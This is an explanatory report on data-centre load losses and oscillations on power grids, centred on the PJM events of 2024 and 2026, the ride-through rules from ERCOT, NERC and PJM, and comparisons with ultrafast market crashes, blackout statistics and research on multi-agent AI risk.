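At 07:56 on Wednesday 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure caused a fault on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia. Relays cleared the fault normally, but data centres switched to backup power, which took 2,970 MW of demand off the grid. This raised the voltage enough that more data centres disconnected, removing another 1,099 MW.

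The published totals differ. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but Dominion gave the combined loss as approximately 3,800 MW. Demand across PJM's whole area fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. In November PJM (2026) put the loss at nearly 3,900 MW.

This event differs from the one in 2024 because of its second wave. The first wave was a common-mode response to the fault, but the second, 37 per cent as large, began a cascade. Whether another wave follows depends on how close the remaining data centres are to their voltage limits, which grid operators often do not know.

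Dip counters cannot readily explain the first wave either. PJM and Dominion described a single fault, and a counter set to three dips should not operate after one. In *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation to PJM's members, Wharton (2026) gave only "voltage ride-through performance" as the likely cause of the loss. If that explanation is right, removing the counters would have prevented most of the 2024 loss but not the larger one in 2026.

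PJM cut generation and used equipment that absorbs reactive power to lower the voltage. It brought the balance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes; NERC's standards allow 30. Ting Labs, which has 1.4 million sensors in homes, recorded the disturbance across the entire eastern grid. In its data, the sharpest effects lasted about two minutes, and frequency recovered fully in roughly ten.

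Sources agree more about the measurements than about the danger. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability in August, but by November, when it was asking for new rules, it wrote of "serious threats" to the grid. The Uptime Institute's *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026) presented the event as a narrow escape. The nine-minute recovery supports PJM's August account of what happened that morning. The second wave is more concerning, because operators have no time to stop one disconnection from causing the next.

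### Power swings from AI training

A data centre can disturb the grid without disconnecting. When a company trains a large AI model, tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work in step. Each processes its share of the data, and then all exchange results before the next round can begin. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a GPU draws close to its rated power while computing, but its draw can fall almost to the idle level during the exchange.

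The synchronisation makes these changes important for the grid. Suppose that 10,000 servers each vary their demand by 5 kilowatts. If they do so in step, the total swing is

10,000 × 5 kW = 50 MW

If their timing is random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical swing grows only with the square root of the number of servers:

√10,000 × 5 kW = 0.5 MW

Ordinary computing for many unrelated users is closer to the second case. Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA report that AI training can make a single data centre's demand swing by tens of megawatts.

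A regular swing is most dangerous when it matches a frequency at which the grid tends to oscillate. In a simple oscillator with a damping ratio of 5 per cent, a repeated push at the natural frequency produces ten times the response to a steady push of the same strength (1 / (2 × 0.05)). At twice the natural frequency, it produces only about a third of the response to a steady push. A real grid has many natural frequencies, which shift as lines and power stations go in and out of service.

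Choukse and colleagues recorded the power use of a large AI training job and found that most of its variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. This range includes swings between distant regions of a grid, which are usually below 1 Hz, and swings between neighbouring power stations, at about 1 to 2.5 Hz. It also includes the two oscillations before the Iberian blackout, at 0.63 and 0.21 Hz, although AI training was not involved in those.

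The researchers also warn of damage to steam turbine shafts, but by their own figures this risk is less direct. Shafts twist at natural frequencies of about 7 Hz and above, faster than most of the variation the researchers measured. An abrupt on-off pattern also contains faster components, so a 3 Hz cycle could have one at 9 Hz, but it would be only a third as strong as the 3 Hz component.

A disturbance in January 2019 suggests how far a regular swing can spread. An unstable power station in Florida drove an oscillation with a force of about 200 MW until the unit went out of service. The oscillation caused no serious disruption. Choukse and colleagues argue that a large training job could produce a stronger swing, but the source in Florida was a generator, so the case shows how the grid responds, not how data centres behave. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives more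 direct evidence, reporting that NERC has observed "significant oscillations" from computational loads, developing within seconds.

The grid's controls respond to the training job, but the job runs on its own schedule regardless of the grid, so these are not control interactions in the strict sense. The obvious remedy is therefore to smooth the demand at its source, and Choukse and colleagues compared three ways to do so.

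The first is software that gives GPUs extra calculations whenever their power is about to fall. One version, called Firefly, slowed training by less than 5 per cent, but it wasted energy and other processors had to monitor it constantly. A fault in the software could also crash the training job.

NVIDIA built the second method into its GB200 chips, which can limit how fast their power changes and keep it above a set minimum. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 per cent of rated power, the job used 10.5 per cent more energy. That increase would add 10.5 MW to a job that averages 100 MW. The chips also allow brief peaks of at least 110 per cent, so even with that minimum, their power can still vary by 20 per cent of its rated value. This would not satisfy a utility that allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW.

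Batteries or capacitors in the server racks are the third option. They charge during the exchange of results and discharge during the calculations, so they waste little energy. But they cost more and would have to be very large to cover the start or end of a whole job. NVIDIA notes that power stations can take one to 90 minutes to follow a sudden rise in demand. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage with smoothing in the GPUs, and adding a monitor that slows the job if a dangerous frequency appears. Companies could also train models with less synchronisation, but this can make training less accurate or slower to converge.

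### The argument over ride-through

Grid operators want data centres to stay connected through any fault that relays clear normally. ERCOT (2026) argues that when a large customer disconnects suddenly, frequency and voltage can shift far enough to disconnect other equipment, turning a manageable event into a wider outage. It has recorded several disturbances that the grid would otherwise have handled without incident. After the July 2026 event, Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early.

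The problem will grow if nothing changes. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing load and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, told a committee in September that this type of operation was "unsustainable" (PJM, 2026).

Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, explains in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a data centre loses nothing by switching to batteries, while the failure of a rack of servers "costs everything". It is therefore rational for each owner to set the switch to happen early. Companies then copied the same designs across sites, and other grid users had to absorb the effects.

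If a data centre rode through a disturbance, the disturbance would reach further into the building. Some UPS software also does not allow the necessary changes. Savalia expects that some sites would need redesigns lasting several years and that others cannot comply with their present equipment. Crypto mines have no batteries to carry their computers through a voltage dip. Wharton writes in a summary of the Texas events that improvements there are unlikely to solve the problem for faults affecting more than one phase.

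The two sides are closer than this suggests, because a battery UPS can supply a data centre's servers during a fault and return the demand to the grid immediately afterwards. In July 2024, most of the lasting loss of demand came only at the third dip, which indicates that many sites had done this twice in the previous 16 seconds. The harder questions are how many dips a site should tolerate, how high a voltage it should accept, and how quickly it should reconnect to the grid.

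Savalia wants owners to retire counters that keep a site off the grid for hours, and to coordinate their other settings with the local reclosing sequence. He asks utilities, in return, to publish those sequences so that owners can coordinate with them. In its review, NERC also asked utilities to consider sensitive customers when they configure reclosing.

Planning rules give owners another reason to cooperate. When a site's settings are uncertain, ERCOT tells planners to assume that the site trips if voltage stays below 0.75 per unit for 20 milliseconds, and that it stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. All six dips in July 2024 would have met that condition. An owner who documents better performance than this gets a more favourable model.

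### From alerts to binding rules

For most of this period, NERC's mandatory standards did not apply to data centres, so NERC sent its alert of 4 May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), to grid companies. It was the third alert at the highest level in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). Recipients had to report on seven "essential actions" by 3 August, but they did not have to carry them out.

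The actions include collecting UPS settings, installing fault recorders and, where possible, testing new sites with voltage 10 per cent above and below normal. Another is for grid companies to make sure that normally cleared faults do not interrupt supply to computational loads, but the definition of an interruption excludes reductions that the customer's own equipment initiates. All the data centres that disconnected in 2024 did so in this way. To address such reductions, the alert calls for grid companies to work with customers on better ride-through where possible.

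On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, FERC ordered NERC to file initial standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). NERC had already intended to file by the end of the year, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered. FERC also expected NERC to propose rules for registering the owners of computational loads, so that standards could apply to them directly.

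The first standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October, as Patel (2026), in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, reported. NERC and PJM then sent separate proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. The rules differ in whether they address ride-through itself:

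| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Sets ride-through limits |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's rule for Texas | In force since 1 August 2026 | Yes |
| NERC's first standards | Proposed | No |
| NERC's later standards | Expected in 2027 | Planned |
| PJM's new requirements | Filed on 16 November 2026 | Yes |

NERC's working group is drafting the request that would begin work on a ride-through standard. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that a draft paper from the group recommends the Texas rule as a starting point, with local changes where a grid needs them. The Texas rule also covers how data centres return to normal operation, because returning too quickly would create a new disturbance.

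In June, FERC told PJM that its tariff, which sets its terms of service, lacked ride-through requirements for large loads. In November, ahead of the national standard, PJM filed a proposal that would require computational loads of 50 MW or more to ride through specified voltage and frequency disturbances from 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before operating, while existing sites would have a year and could keep their present settings until January 2028. PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if data centres had followed them. Limits on how fast demand may change are to come later.

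The 50 MW threshold in PJM's proposed rule may leave a gap. NERC's draft registration criteria start at 20 MW, for sites connected at 60,000 volts or more with at least 1 MW of computing equipment. In July 2024, about 60 connections lost 1,500 MW, an average of 25 MW each. Many of the sites were probably larger than 25 MW, because one data centre may have several connections and some kept part of their demand on the grid. But if a substantial share were below 50 MW, they could still disconnect together without breaking the proposed rule.

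## How far grid events resemble ultrafast events in financial markets

Stock markets are the usual example of machines that interact faster than people can respond. The best-known study is *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). For its preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched millisecond records of stock prices for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted an event when a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, roughly a dozen or more per trading day. One crash lasted 25 milliseconds.

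The sizes of events longer than a second fitted a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but not negligibly so. The power law no longer fitted crashes when the sample included those shorter than about 650 milliseconds, or spikes when it included those shorter than about 950 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to notice a checkmate, so Johnson and colleagues concluded that machines alone set prices on shorter timescales.

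They attributed the events to crowding, in which many traders use the same strategy. In their model, N traders watch the last m price movements, and each trader uses whichever of its few strategies has recently worked best. The market has 2^(m+1) different strategies. Fast programs have to be simple, which makes m small. With 1,000 traders and m = 3, there are only 16 strategies, or about 60 traders for each, so large groups buy or sell together without intending to. With m = 12, there are 8,192 strategies, and few traders share the same one. Typical price swings grow in proportion to N in the crowded market but only to √N in the diverse one. In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson called a group that acts together in this way a "cyber mob". Swings in the total power demand of servers similarly grow in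 proportion to the number of servers when they train an AI model in step, but only to its square root when their demand varies at random.

Johnson and colleagues did not know who had placed each order, and they acknowledged that they might need this information to test other explanations. Later evidence supports a simpler cause. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* that a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of events. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) studied 100 heavily traded US stocks and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, which indicates that few offers were available. Many events came just after the market opened or closed.

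Ultrafast events in financial markets are a weaker example of machines reacting to one another than their reputation suggests. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that brief shortages of offers were a more likely cause than such reactions, although they lacked full records of the offers and did not rule out other mechanisms. The higher count in 2021 does not show a trend, because 444 of the events were in American Airlines shares on a single day, during a burst of forced buying.

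### Comparing the two feature by feature

| Feature | Ultrafast price events | Grid events |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under 1.5 seconds by definition | Milliseconds for an inverter to stop, often seconds for a cascade |
| Number of devices | Usually unknown | From the controllers of one wind farm to thousands of small generators |
| Shared settings | Inferred from a model | Often confirmed by device logs or manufacturers |
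| Effect on one another | Through prices, but disputed | Strong in cascades and control interactions, weak in most common-mode trips |
| Learning | Traders in the model switch strategies according to past results | None, though people change settings afterwards |
| Opposing goals | Traders compete for profit | Each control protects or regulates its own equipment |
| Emergency stop | Exchanges can halt trading | Relays shed load or separate regions, but the grid cannot pause |

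Grid events resemble ultrafast market events most closely in speed. In South Australia, the interconnector disconnected about 0.7 seconds after the last group of wind farms stopped, roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice a checkmate. The consequences differ much more. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports that ultrafast price events directly affect only single stocks, and that many market participants have stopped tracking them because they are so common. Braun and colleagues found that a quarter of the prices had almost recovered after one trade. Large grid disturbances are rarer, but they can leave millions of people without power for hours.

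The resemblance depends less on the number of devices than on whether they affect one another. In the market model, traders respond to a price that their own orders then change. Most of the North American solar trips lacked this feedback loop, because the inverters responded to a fault that would have tripped many of them regardless of what the others did. The loop was present in Spain, where each loss of generation raised the voltage for the remaining plants, and in the second wave of data-centre disconnections in July 2026. These cases resemble the market model more closely, although the devices followed fixed limits.

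Grid controls also do not abandon losing strategies, as a trader can. The response of the wind turbines in South Australia depended on how many voltage dips they had already counted, but the same sequence of dips would always have produced the same response. No control gained anything when another one tripped. The machines do not compete with each other, although their owners' interests can conflict. For example, when a data centre switches to batteries to protect its servers, other grid users bear the effects.

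Circuit breakers in markets and power grids are largely different despite the shared name. A market circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far, which gives people time to think. A grid circuit breaker disconnects one piece of equipment, and the rest of the grid has to adjust immediately. Load shedding is the nearest equivalent to a trading halt because it is meant to stop a decline, but it has to work while electricity continues to flow. It was too slow in South Australia and probably made the high voltage worse in Spain.

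### The case for the comparison

Grid events show that rules that make sense for individual machines can fail badly in combination. In South Australia, the turbine counters and reclosers were each sensible on their own. But the grid operator did not know the counters' limits, many turbines had the same limits, and nobody had time to intervene once the sequence began.

Power grids also provide stronger evidence than the market study that many simple machines with a common rule can act together before people respond. Manufacturers confirmed the cause of the Blue Cut frequency trips on their own inverters, whereas Johnson and colleagues had to infer shared strategies from price patterns.

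The remedies are also similar in that both make responses less uniform. In the market model, adding traders with random strategies reduced the size of a price event by a factor of up to √2, and adding traders whose strategies opposed the popular ones reduced it by about a factor of ten. Germany staggered the disconnection limits of its older solar inverters so that they would not all disconnect at once. Neither remedy has been tested in a real event of the kind it was meant to prevent, but the German one rests on simpler assumptions, because an inverter does not change its threshold when neighbouring inverters change theirs.

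### The case against it

The 2013 paper is about how competition pushed trading beyond human reaction times, so that people could no longer influence prices at every stage of a sudden movement. Johnson and colleagues describe a new transatlantic cable that would save traders 5 milliseconds and a chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds. Fault protection on power grids, by contrast, was always meant to act before people could, because a short circuit can destroy equipment in the time an operator would need to understand an alarm.

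Grid operators do much of their work before a fault, by holding reserves and limiting flows. Johnson and colleagues write that financial markets have no real-time controller and depend on well-chosen trading rules. No person controls a power grid in the first second after a fault either, but operators can adjust its operating conditions every few minutes, for example by limiting imports when inertia is low.

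Such limits are possible because the underlying physics is known. The RoCoF formula predicts how fast frequency will begin to fall after a given loss of generation. No comparable equation predicts a share's next price, because that depends on how traders choose to respond.

This objection is convincing for the physical behaviour of the grid but less so for its controls. Engineers could explain the solar trips afterwards, but their models had failed to predict most of them because the models lacked important settings. A missing setting is fixed, though, and someone can find it in a device or a manufacturer's records, whereas traders may abandon a strategy as soon as it begins to lose money. Grid events are therefore good precedents for hidden, correlated failures but poor ones for machines that adapt to one another or compete.

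### Failures that appear only in the first seconds

Research on cascades helps explain how a grid can pass a planning test and still fail within seconds. In a common test, planners simulate the loss of one line, calculate the steady flows that would follow and check whether any remaining line is overloaded. Schäfer, Witthaut and colleagues also simulated the swings before the new steady state in *Dynamically induced cascading failures in power grids* (2018). They treated each part of the network as a rotating mass and calculated the flow on each line from the sine of the difference in voltage phase angle between its ends. They removed a line as soon as its flow exceeded a chosen fraction of its theoretical maximum.

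The smallest example has two generators, three consumers and seven lines, with the limit set at 60 per cent. The steady-state calculation predicted that this network could safely lose a particular line. In the full simulation, another line exceeded its limit about one second after the first failure, and the resulting cascade disconnected the entire network.

The difference comes from overshoot. When a line fails, the flow on another line swings around its new level before settling. If damping is weak, its first peak is approximately

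F(peak) = F(old) + 2 × (F(new) − F(old))

Suppose the flow on a line starts at 0.40 of its maximum and eventually settles at 0.52. Before settling, it peaks at 0.40 + 2 × 0.12, or 0.64. If the limit is 0.60, the line trips, even though its final flow would have been acceptable.

Schäfer and colleagues then used the layout of Spain's high-voltage grid, simplified to 98 nodes and 175 lines. One initial failure led to the loss of 14 lines in seven seconds, while another caused no further failures. The study's preprint, *Dynamically induced cascading failures in supply networks* (2017), reports that an initial failure affected six lines on average, compared with one in the steady-state analysis. Most initial failures did little or no further damage, but the worst cascades, on networks whose lines differed in capacity, removed up to 85 per cent of the lines.

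The simulated failures spread at a realistic speed. During the European disturbance of 2006, 33 high-voltage lines tripped in 80 seconds, 30 of them in the first 19. The simulated numbers of failed lines are much less reliable as estimates of real risk. Schäfer and colleagues knew the layout of the Spanish grid but had to estimate the properties of its lines and the distribution of power. The six-line average also comes from a network set so close to its limit that a slightly lower tolerance would have overloaded some lines before anything failed. In the main simulations, overloaded lines tripped immediately, whereas real ones can often carry an overload for minutes. The researchers examined delayed trips separately.

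A more basic limitation is that the model holds voltage constant, so it could not have reproduced the cascade that blacked out Spain in 2025, in which rising voltage disconnected generators. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* points out that models of this type also leave out controls that begin to act after a few seconds or when a measurement passes a threshold, and that these controls need models of their own. The study by Schäfer and colleagues is best read as showing that a fixed limit and ordinary swings in power are enough to produce a fast cascade, even among lines that neither learn nor compete.

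### What the sizes of blackouts show

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and David Newman approached cascades through statistics. They studied the sizes of past blackouts and argued that the largest ones are a normal product of how grids develop. The first widely analysed data set covered North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. Its largest events roughly followed a power law, in which the probability density of a blackout of size x is

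p(x) ∝ x^(−α)

When α is 2, the number of blackouts larger than x is proportional to 1/x, so blackouts above 10,000 MW are ten times rarer than those above 1,000 MW. If every additional 1,000 MW halved the number instead, blackouts above 10,000 MW would be 512 times rarer. Engineers call the first distribution heavy-tailed.

*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects exponents from several studies, including one of seven years of European outages:

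| Region | Measure of size | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Energy not supplied | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| North America | Power lost | 2.0 |
| New Zealand | Energy not supplied | About 1.6 |
| China | Energy not supplied | 1.8 |
| Norway | Power lost | 1.7 |
| Europe | Energy not supplied | 1.7 |
| Europe | Power lost | 2.1 |

These figures depend on the choice of data and method. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) explains that a power law can hold only above some minimum size, so the analyst has to decide where the tail begins. It then tests how well a power law fits the tail and rejects it if the p-value is 0.1 or less. Large blackouts are rare, so a few events can strongly affect the result.

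Whatever its cause, the heavy tail means that planners cannot dismiss the largest blackouts as too rare to matter. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* confirmed the tail in North American data and concluded that large blackouts carry much more total risk than small ones. With an exponent of 2, that conclusion holds only if cost grows faster than blackout size. But even if cost is proportional to lost power, blackouts between 1,000 and 10,000 MW cost about as much in total as those between 100 and 1,000 MW.

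The explanation is more controversial. Carreras and colleagues proposed that growing demand pushes a grid towards its limits while engineers strengthen the lines that prove most vulnerable. Together, these processes keep the grid near a point where a disturbance can be almost any size. Physicists call this self-organised criticality. The researchers' OPA simulation models the process.

*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* reported that the times between blackouts did not follow the exponential pattern predicted by the theory of self-organised criticality. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) used a different cascade model, in which blackouts were often either small or very large, with few in between. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offered a rival explanation. City populations also follow a power law, so a cascade that cuts off a region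 may produce a heavy-tailed number of affected customers because a few cities are very large. The 2023 study reported mixed evidence. Outages looked random over short periods, but over longer ones the pattern was compatible with self-organised criticality, with repair capacity as the balancing force.

None of these explanations depends on controls acting within a second. In the account by Carreras and colleagues, the important feedback comes from investments people make over years. A power law is also a poor sign of machine interaction. Johnson and colleagues found one in the slower price events and took its absence in the faster ones as evidence that machines had taken over. The blackout statistics support planning for large failures, but they do not strengthen the comparison with ultrafast trading.

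### Power grids in research on AI risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) briefly uses power grids as a precedent. It lists blackouts, flash crashes, ecosystem collapse and political unrest as examples of network effects outside AI, to show that a component can behave differently in a network than it does alone. It adds that the power lines most likely to bring down a network need not be the largest or most heavily loaded. Schäfer and colleagues likewise found that predicted swings in power identified dangerous lines better than the lines' initial load did.

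Hammond and colleagues also mention power grids as a place where interacting systems may become unstable, and cite research on how coordinated false information about electricity use could cause blackouts. But none of their thirteen case studies concerns a grid. Their main example of fast feedback is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. They note that later studies found high-frequency trading contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Their suggestion of enforced pauses between AI systems also comes from financial markets.

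Hammond and colleagues are also concerned that many AI agents may depend on a few underlying models and therefore fail together. The common-mode trips in power grids would best fit this concern, although the report does not use a grid example there. The report is mainly about advanced agents that can adapt, and the grid controls in these events could not adapt.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) treats the grid more as a target. It warns that AI agents could amplify a cascade by attacking several points at once, and it cites the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine that cut power to about 225,000 households. That attack is evidence that a grid is vulnerable to deliberate, coordinated disruption, but it is weak evidence of what happens when ordinary controls respond to the same fault with no attacker involved.
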